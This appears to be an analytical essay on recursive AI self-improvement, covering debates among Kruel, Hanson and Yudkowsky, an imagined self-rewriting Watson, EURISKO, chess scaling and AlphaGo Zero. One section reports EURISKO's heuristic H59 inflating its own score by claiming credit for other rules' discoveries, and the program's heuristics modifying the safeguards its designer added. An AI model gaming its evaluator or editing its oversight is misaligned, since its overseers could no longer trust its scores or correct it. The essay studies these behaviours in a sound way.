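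The next step is to let the editor rewrite itself. This makes a tipping point possible for the first time, because Watson is now improving the part of itself that finds improvements. Suppose one rewrite makes the editor 10 percent more productive. If the better editor then finds a rewrite worth 12 percent, and the one after that is worth even more, the gain stays above 1 for as long as the pattern lasts. If the next two rewrites are instead worth 5 and 2.5 percent, the improvements follow Chalmers's fading series.

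This loop would be very slow because its evaluator is still the quiz score. Watson can test a scoring program by running it on old clues, but it can evaluate an editor only by counting how many useful scoring programs the editor produces. Suppose each attempt takes an hour to test and one in ten succeeds. To distinguish an editor that succeeds 11 percent of the time from a 10 percent editor that got lucky, Watson would need about 3,600 attempts, which take 150 days. It could identify an editor that was twice as good within three days, but improvements of that size are presumably rare. And as Watson's score approached 100 percent, there would be fewer wrong answers left to use in comparing editors.

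The last addition is hardware. On a single processor core, the 2011 program needed about two hours for a clue, and IBM got this down to seconds by spreading the work over nearly 3,000 cores. If Watson could rent ten times as many machines for its experiments, the 150-day test would take 15 days. This would shorten the generation time, but the quiz would still limit what Watson could learn to do. Watson would also have to pay for the machines. First prize in the 2011 match was $1 million, but few quiz shows would let it compete again. If Watson found other work, each dollar it spent on computing might earn more than a dollar, but like a chain of bakeries, it could grow this way without getting any better at what it does.

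Under these assumptions, Watson never becomes an existential risk. The gain might pass 1 when the editor starts to rewrite itself, but the loop would then produce an extremely good quiz player and run out of things to improve. Watson could become dangerous only if someone also replaced the quiz with an open-ended evaluator, such as profit or success in scientific research, and let Watson act outside the quiz. Then better editing and more hardware might keep improving its performance, and might also give it other abilities.

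This is at least the kind of answer that Kruel said nobody could give, but it depends heavily on an editor that no one in 2012 knew how to build and on made-up numbers for how fast good rewrites run out. So Kruel was right that the phrase "recursive self-improvement" did not contain an answer, but the question was answerable.

### A result without a mechanism

Kruel had made the charge of vagueness at length in *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, which predates the Watson question. People at the Singularity Institute often called the case for danger "disjunctive", meaning that any one of many paths would be enough to lead to disaster. Kruel replied that all the paths depended on the same two ideas, artificial general intelligence and explosive self-improvement, which nobody had defined. He argued that these ideas sounded simple only because ordinary language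 is vague, and that a precise definition would turn each into a long list of requirements, all of which would have to be met for the scenario to happen.

Kruel illustrated this with a woman named Mary, who will buy something at the supermarket if she is hungry, thirsty, or needs a coffee machine. Having so many possible reasons makes her trip seem likely. But she also needs money, and the shop must be open. If it is closed, she can't buy anything there, however many reasons she has. He added that he didn't even know whether Mary was a human or a dog.

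One commenter called the choice between disjunctive and conjunctive arguments a false dichotomy, because any argument in one form has an equivalent in the other. For example, suppose Mary goes shopping if she is either hungry or thirsty, she has money, and the shop is open. Equivalently, she goes if she is hungry, has money, and the shop is open, or if she is thirsty, has money, and the shop is open. The commenter is right, and since both descriptions have the same probability, we can't judge how likely a runaway is from the form of the argument.

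A longer list of requirements does not by itself make an event less likely. If Mary's trip has a hundred requirements, it is about 90 percent likely when each requirement is 99.9 percent likely given the ones before it, but the chance falls to about 1 in 40,000 when each is 90 percent likely. In a 2011 interview that Kruel quotes, Karnofsky too saw the institute's plans as depending on many questionable assumptions, but he granted that anyone can rephrase a prediction as an endless series of conditions. Another commenter told Kruel that he had left open the possibility that the risk was small without arguing for it, and that he needed to name the conditions.

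### The five premises

*Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* does name them. Kruel wrote P(FOOM) for the probability that an AI undergoes explosive self-improvement, and set it equal to P(P1∧P2∧P3∧P4∧P5), the probability that these five premises are all true:

1. Fast, and therefore dangerous, recursive self-improvement is logically possible.
2. It is physically possible.
3. It is economically feasible.
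4. It is the default outcome of creating artificial general intelligence.
5. People will develop artificial general intelligence quickly.

Kruel gave several reasons to doubt even the first premise. He argued that a simple goal may be extremely hard to reach, since mathematicians took almost four hundred years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which can be stated in one sentence. In his email to Karnofsky, he also passed on a correspondent's more technical argument that finding a better version of a general problem-solver might belong to a class of problems for which computing time grows extremely fast with problem size. In that case, an AI would improve a little and then make little further progress.

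This would be a real mechanism for levelling off, but a commenter on another of Kruel's posts explained why it might not apply. The theory describes how computing time grows as problems become very large, but the problems an AI has to solve may be small enough to manage. The AI would also need only a design somewhat better than its own, not the best possible one.

Kruel argued that self-improvement might be possible but never worth the resources it would take. His best illustration was an antimatter bomb, which is physically possible. Half a gram of antimatter would match the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, but by the estimate he cites, producing that much would take two billion years. He also argued that an AI able to predict its own improved versions must understand itself, so its makers could use the same methods to see what it was planning. But this assumes the makers would have the time and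 skill to use those methods.

Kruel assigned no probabilities to his premises, but a reader who did so and multiplied them could get a result that is far too low. Anything economically feasible is also physically possible, and anything physically possible is also logically possible. If each of the first three premises has a probability of 50 percent, multiplying them gives 12.5 percent. But the third premise implies the other two, so the chance that all three are true is 50 percent.

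The other two premises are stronger than a runaway requires. Self-improvement need not be the default outcome, because one exception could be enough. If each of fifty independent projects had a 5 percent chance of starting a runaway, the chance of at least one would be about 92 percent. The last premise concerns how quickly people reach general intelligence, but a runaway would happen after that. Kruel included it because slow development would give people time to learn from small mistakes. This affects how much damage a runaway would do more than whether one would occur.

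A runaway might also have several routes, such as better software, cheaper chips or much larger investment. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* states the general rule that a disaster needing several conditions at once can't be more likely than the least likely of them, while a disaster that any one of several conditions would cause is at least as likely as the most likely of them. A realistic model combines both kinds of risk. Suppose there are three routes, each with five independent conditions at 70 percent. A single route then has a 17 percent chance of succeeding. If the routes have no conditions in common, the chance that at least one succeeds is 42 percent. If they share two of the five, it is 35 percent, and adding more routes could never raise it above 49 percent, the chance that both shared conditions hold.

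So Kruel was right that shared requirements put a ceiling on the probability, however many paths people can imagine, but he didn't show that the ceiling is low.

A list of conditions can just as easily give a high number. In another exchange, a commenter offered Kruel six assumptions about technology. One was that human intelligence is mainly responsible for technology (about 90 percent), and another was that machines able to develop technology would be much better at it than people (at least 95 percent). Together the six gave a probability of more than 80 percent, but only that people could in principle build such machines, not that the machines would improve at any particular speed. Kruel objected to putting numbers on informal arguments at all. That objection is reasonable, but it also leaves little use for his own formula.

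A third participant doubted the assumption about human intelligence. He argued that technology depends heavily on tinkering, so it would not advance twice as fast if everyone thought twice as quickly, because people would still have to build and test things. In Burtsev's terms, his doubt concerns χ, the fraction of an improvement that gets through testing and reaches the next system.

### Romans, Spaniards and the burden of proof

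Kruel imagined sending a hundred leading scientists and military strategists back in time to destroy the Roman Empire. He thought they would fail even with machine guns, because they would run out of ammunition and could not build factories to make more. Their knowledge would be useless without the civilisation that produced it, and he expected an AI to have the same difficulty.

One commenter replied, "Imagine a group of 530 Spaniards...", alluding to the conquest of the Aztecs. Others added that the Spaniards had climbed a volcano to collect sulphur for gunpowder and had put local people to work. Kruel's defenders answered that Rome was larger and better armed than the Aztecs, and that the Spaniards could not have made a computer chip with any amount of local labour.

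The commenters then argued about speed. A mind running on a computer might have thousands of years of thinking time before people noticed its plans. Another commenter observed that building an industry takes decades of work by other people, which fast thinking does little to shorten. How much Watson could gain from hardware also depends on whether fast thinking can shorten that work. This matters less for software, because a system can test many of its ideas on existing machines.

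Several people told Kruel to read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays, before arguing further. He had read about thirty of the essays, and he asked which ones made the case for a runaway. The most patient of the commenters who had recommended the series looked down the list, was surprised to find none that did so directly, and suggested that Kruel start with the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. The lack of such an essay is better evidence for the charge of vagueness than anything in Kruel's formula.

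But a believer's failure to name the tipping point does not show that there isn't one. An engineer can be right to close an old bridge without knowing which lorry would bring it down. In the 2012 discussion, Kruel's challenger admitted that nobody knew what to expect from the first program able to improve itself faster than human experts could improve it. He wrote that it might not be very impressive, but he thought it would probably be a big deal. The bridge comparison is imperfect because Kruel asked why there would be a tipping point as well as where. The engineer can explain why heavy loads break bridges and give a range of weights that would do it. Believers in 2012 had a rough explanation for a tipping point but, like everyone else, could not give a range for where it would occur.

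Kruel thought believers had to support their "extraordinary beliefs" or make them more specific before he had to rebut them. Three commenters on *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* answered him. One said that there was no such thing as a "vague possibility", and that if Kruel thought explosive self-improvement had a 5 percent chance, he should say so instead of complaining generally about uncertainty. Another thought that caution should be the default, because no analysis is accurate enough to dismiss a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone. A third argued that even weak evidence of a problem justifies paying some people to study it.

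Kruel had a good reply to the demand for a figure. If he had read some convincing blog posts by an amateur who claimed that a particle accelerator might destroy the universe, he might have put the chance at 20 percent and been wrong by many orders of magnitude. His critic answered that if one in five such arguments pointed to a real problem, 20 percent would be the right estimate beforehand. That is true, but nobody had any idea what fraction of such arguments are right.

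The two sides were closer on the need for research than they sounded. Kruel agreed that sound arguments were enough to justify "further attention and research". But he objected to letting such arguments outweigh dangers supported by direct evidence, such as climate change, and to funding one institute because the imagined stakes were so high.

The burden of proof therefore depends on what each person is claiming. Anyone who says that a runaway is likely, or that it would take only weeks, needs some reason to expect a gain above 1 and a short generation time. Someone who asks for research needs far less support. But Kruel also made a strong claim of his own when he wrote, in the email with the Watson question, that there "will never be a mind that can quickly and vastly improve itself". Defending it would require showing that the gain always stays below 1 or that the cycles are always slow,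 and he showed neither. Elsewhere he was more careful. He said that, if forced, he would give about a 1 percent chance that somebody would soon find a simple algorithm that improved itself until it took over. He also said that AI might be dangerous even without such a runaway.

### Attempts to be more specific

Hanson had mocked the same vagueness in 2011. He imagined someone discovering a grand theory of "betterness", using it to become better at everything, including theories of betterness, and soon ruling the world. The story is silly because "better" is only a word for whatever we want, and the things we want share no mechanism to discover. Hanson thought "intelligence" was a similar kind of word. A year earlier he had told a similar story about a mathematical theory of cities, whose inventors design a perfect city, collect trillions in rent and spend the money on conquest.

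Hanson's critics replied that intelligence, unlike betterness, may have a common core. One suggested that the core was inductive inference, the ability to predict new cases from old ones. He noted that a powerful theory of it already existed, but admitted that the theory did not explain how to build anything. Hanson conceded that a general theory of intelligence might exist, but doubted that it would add much power.

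Watson fits Hanson's view well. Its skill came from dozens of scoring programs, each useful for some clues, and no single part controlled the rest. In 2014 Hanson argued that intelligence in general, by which he meant the average ability to do many mental tasks, depends on a great many separate modules, so there is "no one place to improve it". He compared people who expect a runaway to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that industry is coming and imagines a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square.

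Hanson set out a fuller case in his book *The Age of Em*. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduced the passage and called Hanson one of the best-informed critics of the idea. Hanson disputes a precise scenario in which a small team finds a big innovation in the architecture, or overall design, of its AI. This quickly leads to other innovations, and within days or months the team's AI is better than the rest of the world combined at stealing or innovating. His fifteen reasons for doubt include that overall design had mattered only modestly in sixty years of AI research, that hardware seemed to drive progress in algorithms, and that few important advances come from lone geniuses.

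This version requires more than a gain above 1. If every laboratory uses AI in its research and buys or copies the others' advances, progress may accelerate everywhere while no project gets far ahead. A single project can take over only if its loop is much stronger than everyone else's. Hanson's reasons are therefore stronger against a sudden takeover by one small team than against faster progress across the whole field. Some of them are also less well supported than they look. A reader commenting on Muehlhauser's post complained that Hanson's sources did not support such confident assertions, and Muehlhauser agreed.

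Another commenter there, J Storrs Hall, proposed a feedback loop driven by money. Once AI visibly works, investors and talented people join the field, results come faster, and those results attract more money. He compared this with aviation, which had almost no funding before 1910 but had scheduled international flights by the end of the 1920s. Hall's mechanism is specific and plausible, but it depends on outside money and talent, so it could produce decades of rapid growth without self-sustaining acceleration.

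In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI*, Alexey Turchin replaced the phrase "self-improving AI" with a list of the levels at which an AI could improve, including hardware, learning, code and goals. He accepted that each level has diminishing returns, but argued that modest improvements on several levels could add up to a mild form of superintelligence even if none of the improvements was recursive. For instance, if Watson doubled its performance on each of five independent levels, it would be 32 times as good overall, even with a feedback gain of zero. Real levels are rarely so independent, but Turchin's argument gives another reason to think AI could become dangerous before a runaway.

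In 2017 the researcher Sebastian Benthall asked how far an AI could improve its predictions just by changing itself. He modelled the AI as a reasoner that begins with certain expectations and revises them as data arrive. Better code can make the AI revise them faster and with less waste, but it cannot supply facts the AI has never observed. Watson could not name the winner of a prize awarded after IBM had compiled its library, however well it rewrote its editor. Benthall concluded that people should worry less about self-modification and more about who has access to data. His conclusion is weaker in fields such as chess and mathematics, where a program can generate new examples and check them without data from the outside world.

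Thorstad makes perhaps the simplest demand, that believers name the quantity they expect to grow. The choice can change the conclusion, as it can with the units of the feedback gain. If Watson's accuracy rises from 90 to 95 to 97.5 percent, the improvements are shrinking, but its average number of clues per mistake doubles each time, from 10 to 20 to 40. Neither figure measures whether Watson is getting better at improving itself. To measure that, one would count the useful changes its editor finds with a fixed amount of computing, and count again after each rewrite.

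## Compilers and EURISKO: early programs applied to themselves

This kind of count is easy to make for an optimizing compiler. A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into machine code that a computer can run. An optimizing compiler also makes the program faster, for instance by moving a calculation out of a loop so that the computer does it once instead of a thousand times. The compiler is itself a program, so it can compile its own source code.

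Suppose a compiler contains fifty optimizations. Its programmers build it with a compiler that does no optimizing, which gives them version A. They use A to compile the same source code again, and then use the result to compile it once more.

| Version | Built with | Time to compile the source code | Optimizations available |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a plain compiler | 100 seconds | 50 |
| B | version A | 60 seconds | 50 |
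| C | version B | 60 seconds | 50 |

Versions B and C are identical, because A and B apply the same fifty optimizations to the same source code. The first round saves 40 seconds and later rounds save nothing, so the feedback gain is zero. Version B finishes sooner than A, but its speed does not give it any new optimizations. The list of optimizations stays fixed, as does the requirement that the compiled program do exactly what its source code specifies.

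Yudkowsky pointed out an exception in *Recursion Magic* (2008), one of his posts in the debate with Hanson. A compiler might have so many optimizations to search through that it runs out of time. A faster version would get further through the search. Suppose the first round makes the compiler 20 percent faster. If the speedup is proportional to the amount of searching, the next version will be 24 percent faster than the original, and the one after that 24.8 percent. Each increase is 0.2 times the one before, a gain of 0.2, so the total speedup will never pass 25 percent.

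Yudkowsky called the assumption of proportionality unrealistic, and the result depends on it more than his example suggests. If the first round had doubled the compiler's speed, the same calculation would give improvements of 100, 200 and 300 percent, continuing without limit. A real compiler would not keep getting faster like this, because the best optimizations run out and every program has some work it cannot skip.

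Some compilers can improve further by recording which parts of a program run most often and concentrating on those. A commenter on *Recursion Magic* described the resulting speed-ups as "worthwhile but modest". The measurements help the compiler choose among its existing optimizations, but people still have to invent new ones.

### Rules that rewrite rules

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, tried to automate that kind of invention. He finished his first attempt, AM (the Automated Mathematician), in 1976. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how Lenat gave AM 115 concepts from set theory, the mathematics of collections, and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to look for extreme examples of a concept. Once AM had the concept of divisors, this rule led it to numbers with only two divisors, which are the primes.

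After about 200 discoveries, AM began producing concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent. Lenat suspected that heuristics written for sets did not suit numbers, and when he added new heuristics by hand, the share rose slightly. AM's fixed heuristics were holding it back, so in his next program, EURISKO, he tried to let the heuristics change too.

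EURISKO stored each concept as a record with labelled slots, which might hold a definition, some examples, its creator's name, and a score from 0 to 1,000 called Worth. Every heuristic had the same kind of record, so a heuristic that could modify a concept could also modify another heuristic, or itself. Lenat explained in *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper on the program, that there was no need to separate rules from rules about rules.

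In one example, a heuristic called H12 had often been useful, and another heuristic recommended generalizing anything that had often been useful. EURISKO considered H12 only when several conditions were all true, so it generalized H12 by making a copy that needed just one of them. It then considered the copy much more often than H12, but the copy was relevant no more often. EURISKO deleted the copy and wrote several new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing "and" with "or" in a rule's conditions. It gave each new heuristic only some chance of being followed and recorded how well it did. The heuristic against replacing "and" with "or" became permanent, as did a variant of another.

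### Winning at Traveller

EURISKO's best-known success was in the science-fiction war game Traveller. In the game's national tournament, each player spent an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of up to 100 different ships. A ship had about fifty features, such as armour and engines, and most had around ten possible settings, so a single ship could have something like 10^50 designs.

Lenat entered 146 concepts describing the game and a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO changed the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and looked for differences that might explain the result. It turned these differences into design rules, which guided the next changes. For example, if energy guns kept losing to well-armoured ships, their Worth fell. According to Johnson, EURISKO simulated about 10,000 battles in total.

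The fleet that won the 1981 tournament had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. Opponents typically brought about twenty ships with one huge gun each. Lenat reported that in a typical battle, EURISKO had 81 ships left against 15 after the first exchange of fire, and 46 against 1 after the fourth. The fleet also included a tiny ship that ordinary weapons could not hit. EURISKO found the value of such a ship in a simulated battle, when a lifeboat survived round after round with the rest of its fleet gone.

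Many of these discoveries were loopholes in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. The simulated battles evaluated designs well for the tournament, but Lenat acknowledged that little of what EURISKO learned from them might apply to real naval design.

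The organizers changed the rules for 1982 and announced the final version only about a week before the tournament. EURISKO won again with a very different fleet, mostly of fast ships with no armour. According to Johnson, the organizers then said they would end the tournaments if Lenat entered and won a third time, so he stopped competing.

The second win is better evidence of recursive self-improvement than the first. Lenat told Johnson that a week would not have been enough for EURISKO to find a winning fleet in 1981. By 1982 it had learned general heuristics about the game, such as choosing nearly, but not quite, extreme designs, and these still worked under the new rules. Its earlier learning had apparently made its later search faster. But Lenat had also gained a year's experience, and nobody ran the 1982 search without the learned heuristics for comparison.

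Lenat reported a more direct comparison from a simulation of biological evolution. The simulated animals hardly improved when EURISKO mutated them at random, but improved quickly when it used heuristics to choose the mutations. One heuristic recorded that two features tended to change together in successful animals. The result shows that heuristics can make a search more productive. A runaway would also require the better search to keep producing better heuristics.

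### How much of this was Lenat?

Lenat let EURISKO run overnight and examined its work each morning, deleting heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding ones he liked. He divided the credit for the 1981 win about 60/40 between himself and the program, and wrote that "neither party could have won alone". By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs and recognized the importance of most of them, while he caught errors that would have wasted a lot of time.

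A contributor to an online discussion, *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, thought it likely that Lenat was the real winner and that EURISKO was only a tool for tedious calculations. This seems too dismissive if Lenat's account is accurate, since he says he had never played the game. But Lenat's 60/40 split of the credit between himself and EURISKO was an impression, and no experiment supports it. His morning reviews were part of the evaluator, so we can't tell from EURISKO's record how much the program would have improved on its own.

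To measure that gain, someone would have to run the program without Lenat. Outsiders could not do this for decades because he never released the code. According to LessWrong's page on EURISKO, the code turned up in the archives of Stanford's AI laboratory after his death in 2023.

### A rule that took credit for other rules

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, H59, soon had a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat was excited but could not see why. He watched it more closely and found that whenever another part of the program produced a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, and the scoring system rewarded it for the discovery.

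This was hard to prevent because the heuristics could modify any safeguard Lenat added to the program. He eventually made a small part of the evaluator fixed again by putting its code where the rest of EURISKO could not change it. EURISKO needed meaningful scores to improve itself, so giving it the power to change everything had made it worse at doing so.

Another heuristic was to delete every heuristic the program had written. EURISKO happened to delete that heuristic among the first, which solved the problem.

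### Why progress stopped

Lenat's 1983 paper has no graph of EURISKO's discoveries over time, and the program was still running when the paper was written, but the paper does contain signs that discoveries were levelling off. During one run, EURISKO set up a separate task list for Traveller. The list shrank as the program ran out of things to try, and after some days the program merged it back into the general games list. In mathematics, EURISKO evaluated about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours and rated 200 of them interesting. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics, but none was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory.

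Lenat thought the main difficulty was representation, the form in which a program stores what it knows. AM had stored its concepts as short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. Lisp suits mathematics so well that a small change to the code for one useful concept often produced another. As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, small changes stopped producing anything useful. Many heuristics were more than a page long from the start, and changing them almost always produced useless rules.

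To remedy this, he split each heuristic among dozens of specialized slots. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and a high percentage of changes worked again. But new subjects kept requiring new kinds of slot, about one for every seven heuristics discovered. EURISKO could define some of these itself but rarely did. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) similarly concluded that discovery programs need a close connection between the form of a representation and its meaning.

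Parts of EURISKO also stayed fixed in practice. Lenat had stored the main control loop in records that the program could edit, but every attempt to improve the loop introduced bugs. EURISKO sometimes sped up its own code by replacing one equality test with a faster one, as an optimizing compiler might, but most of these replacements were errors because the two tests are not always interchangeable. Evaluating a heuristic was also slow. Lenat estimated that it took about ten times as much effort as evaluating an ordinary concept, since the program might have to create and test a dozen concepts to see whether the heuristic helped. The imaginary Watson's editor had the same difficulty.

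Lenat later emphasized a different limit. Looking back on AM and EURISKO in *When Will Machines Learn?*, he wrote that the major bottleneck for programs that acquire knowledge was the lack of a large store of common sense. He was already trying to build one. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) describes large programs as brittle, meaning they fail on problems their builders did not foresee. The Cyc project was supposed to fix this by having people enter everyday facts by hand.

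The explanation based on representation has better evidence, because Lenat changed the representation and the success rate recovered. But the two explanations are compatible, since a program that knew more about programming might have been able to design its own representations and repair its control loop.

### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of it

Yudkowsky saw EURISKO as a loop with a gain below 1. He thought it was in one sense more recursive than human beings, who cannot redesign their brains, but its improvements "did not spark a sufficient number of new self-improvements". He claimed that such loops either fizzle or explode, and EURISKO was an example of one that fizzled.

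*Recursion Magic* argues that EURISKO lacked "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. Its changes were either blind or produced by simple rules, so it had to try many bad ideas to find a good one. This is consistent with Lenat's figures for EURISKO's microchip designs, where only about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting.

Early in his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson used a different example, an imaginary company called UberTool that owns tools useful for improving one another. The company plans to keep its improvements secret and go on making better tools until it can dominate most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success.

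He agreed that tools can improve each other, and that they may do so quickly when the cycles are short and each tool greatly helps the next. But these bursts usually run out. He thought no more than three in human history had been large and lasting enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

Engelbart's team was the closest thing to UberTool that Hanson knew of, but the mouse and its other tools never made the team radically more productive. Engelbart had explained as early as 1962 how computers could help people build better computer tools, and Hanson doubted that seeing modern software back then would have made much difference. This directly challenges Yudkowsky's diagnosis of EURISKO, since Engelbart had plenty of insight and his self-improvement loop was still weak.

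Yudkowsky replied that a computer might give its user a 10 percent advantage on some problems, but people still had to do most of the work, and "the mouse doesn't run off and write better mice". If each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point, he wrote, the outcome might have been different. For Yudkowsky, then, the ability to add was improving the intelligence that makes the improvements, with enough insight to keep finding good changes.

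Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really thought modern tools made an office worker only 10 percent more productive than one in 1950, even at creating better tools. Yudkowsky answered that most of the gain in office work was irrelevant, because only the part that people can reinvest in better tools leads to further improvement. He doubted that computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse. His distinction is right, but his 10 percent was a guess. Another commenter thought 10 percent would be enough if all the workers concentrated on making tools, but it would be enough only if each round of better tools led to another improvement at least as large.

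The computer industry has run such a loop for decades, because engineers use computers to design faster computers. A participant in the discussion under *Sustained Strong Recursion* estimated the loop's strength by imagining that the chip maker Intel had to go back to chips from 1998. By linking many of them together, Intel could probably progress almost as fast, so the feedback from faster chips to chip design was apparently weak. Like Google's faster search engine, better chips helped their makers somewhat, but most of the progress came from people and money.

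Neither man could say how much of the missing ingredient would be enough. Yudkowsky described insight by its effects, and *Recursion Magic* gives no figure for how much intelligence an AI would need before it took off, though a commenter asked for one. Earlier in the debate he had proposed "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource or changes its own structure. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the term. The returns on reinvesting intelligence, which Yudkowsky made the key issue in 2013, are closer to something researchers could measure.

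AM's falling success rate suggests one way to measure insight. If insight is knowledge that guides a search, it should raise the share of attempts that succeed. The count proposed for Watson's editor would therefore have worked for EURISKO too, if Lenat did not intervene between rewrites.

Hanson did not think any single addition would be enough, because he believed good tools need thousands of small insights. He didn't say how many thousands, or show that a program could never accumulate them by itself. His position was closer to Lenat's later view than to Yudkowsky's, and he titled one post "I Heart Cyc". Yudkowsky thought Lenat was wasting his life on Cyc, because an AI would have to generate such knowledge for itself. Language models later acquired much of this knowledge from text people had written, before anyone used them in agents that edit their own code.

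## Chess engines and AlphaGo Zero: improvement inside one game

Chess programs can be rated on the Elo scale, which also ranks human players, whereas Lenat had no standard scale for EURISKO's discoveries. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 percent against them, and one rated 200 points above should score about 75 percent. An average club player is rated around 1500.

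### What computing power buys

A chess engine is a program that plays chess by looking ahead through possible moves and replies and estimating which positions are good for it. If each player always had ten possible moves, an engine would have to evaluate 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) reports that each extra move of depth adds about 200 Elo points on average. With ten possible moves per turn, an engine would need ten times the computing power to gain those 200 points. IBM's engineers used the same figure, 200 points for a tenfold increase in speed, when they planned Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

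Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, or about 73 per doubling. For Go programs, the same increase was associated with a gain of 246 points. Chess programs gained about 38 points a year while their computing power grew by 38 percent a year, so on these figures that growth accounts for about 34 of the 38 points.

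That probably overstates the role of faster computers, because later programs also had better software. Running new software on an old machine separates the two effects. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern engine Stockfish would play at Deep Blue's level on a 1994 desktop computer, and better algorithms have improved play about as much as a hundredfold increase in computing power would.

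The gain per doubling also shrinks as engines get stronger. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* describes more than 110,000 games between engines that could examine different numbers of positions per move. Each doubling added less than the last, until further doublings added almost nothing. In a test of Lc0, a volunteer-built engine also called Leela, Cscuile (2018), in *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling ID 10480 [Leela's Limit Reached]* found only 1 to 7 points per doubling above 400,000 positions a move. Both are hobbyists' tests, but both show the gain shrinking. Chess itself may explain part of this. Experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so two nearly perfect engines will draw most of their games, and their ratings will hardly differ even if one searches much further.

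A chess engine's feedback gain is zero, since winning games neither speeds up its computer nor improves its code. But the returns on computing power, measured by the engine's rating, can diminish, and some critics of the runaway argument think the same would be true of designing machines.

### Felten's argument

The computer scientist Edward Felten made this case in a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. He observed that computer chess ratings had risen in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, although hardware and algorithms had improved exponentially. Felten asked what would happen to Good's intelligence explosion if designing machines were like chess, so that exponential improvements in a machine's intelligence brought only linear improvements in how well it designed machines.

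In that case, intelligence I would grow at a speed proportional to its own logarithm:

dI/dt = log I

Suppose a machine with an intelligence of 10 improves by 1 point a year. At 100 it improves by 2 points a year, and at 10 million by 7, so a millionfold increase in intelligence makes its progress only seven times as fast. Felten notes that intelligence at time T would then grow like T log T, "barely more than linear". In the growth equation, this corresponds to an exponent that keeps falling towards zero.

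A contributor to LessWrong had proposed a similar curve for technology in general, in which each doubling of resources increases capability by the same amount. He had added half a megabyte of memory to a computer in the late 1980s and 2,048 megabytes to another many years later. The second upgrade was about four thousand times larger, but it felt the same because each had doubled the machine's memory. He saw this pattern in rockets, software projects and the brains of animals from worms upwards.

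But chess ratings rise in a straight line partly because the Elo scale is logarithmic. An advantage of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and 800 points means a hundred to one. If we ignore draws, the 242 points gained from ten times the computing power multiply the odds of winning by about four, which is a power law with an exponent of about 0.6. If designing machines followed this law, intelligence would eventually grow like T^2.5. Over a period ten times as long, it would grow more than three hundredfold, whereas T log T would grow only a little more than tenfold. Felten would still be right that there is no explosion, because the exponent is below 1, but progress would be far from linear. As with Watson's accuracy, neither ratings nor odds measure how much a better machine would speed up research.

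Chess may also be a poor model because a designer can look for new methods as well as scale up the old one. In 1977 cryptographers published a 129-digit number and challenged people to find its two prime factors. A classic estimate put the computing time at quadrillions of years, but a team succeeded in 1994, mainly thanks to better algorithms. Go programs also improved through a change of method. For years the best ones relied on hand-coded knowledge, and some could not make use of a faster computer. In the 2000s programmers introduced a new kind of search, and each doubling of computing power began to improve play as it did in chess.

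The LessWrong contributor acknowledged one large exception. Our ancestors' brains only roughly tripled in size over about six million years, yet people acquired language and took over the planet. He suggested that apes already had highly developed brains and lacked only symbolic thought, so adding it had an enormous effect. He didn't expect this to happen with AI, because researchers work on every promising ability at once. If he is wrong about that, adding a single ability could cause a jump even where returns are usually poor.

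Felten acknowledged that nobody can know whether designing machines is like chess, though he found it very plausible. His argument works well against Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. It is weaker as evidence that an explosion won't happen, because it depends entirely on the comparison with chess.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. It had first learned to imitate moves from human games. In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which knew only the rules and started by playing at random. It learned by repeating this loop:

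1. A neural network looks at a position. It gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. A search uses these numbers to explore 1,600 continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. It concentrates on moves that look promising or that it has rarely tried.
3. The program picks a move that the search explored often, and it plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
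4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual results.
5. The new network plays 400 games against the best network so far. If it wins more than 55 percent, it replaces the old one and generates the next 25,000 games.

Suppose the network gives a strong move a probability of only 10 percent. The search tries the move, finds that it leads to good positions, and uses 960 of its 1,600 continuations to explore it. Training then pushes the network's probability towards 60 percent. The next search starts from this better estimate, so it can look for even better moves.

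The fifth step is an evaluator much like the imaginary one for Watson's editor. With 400 games, a new network no stronger than the old one would pass by luck about one time in fifty.

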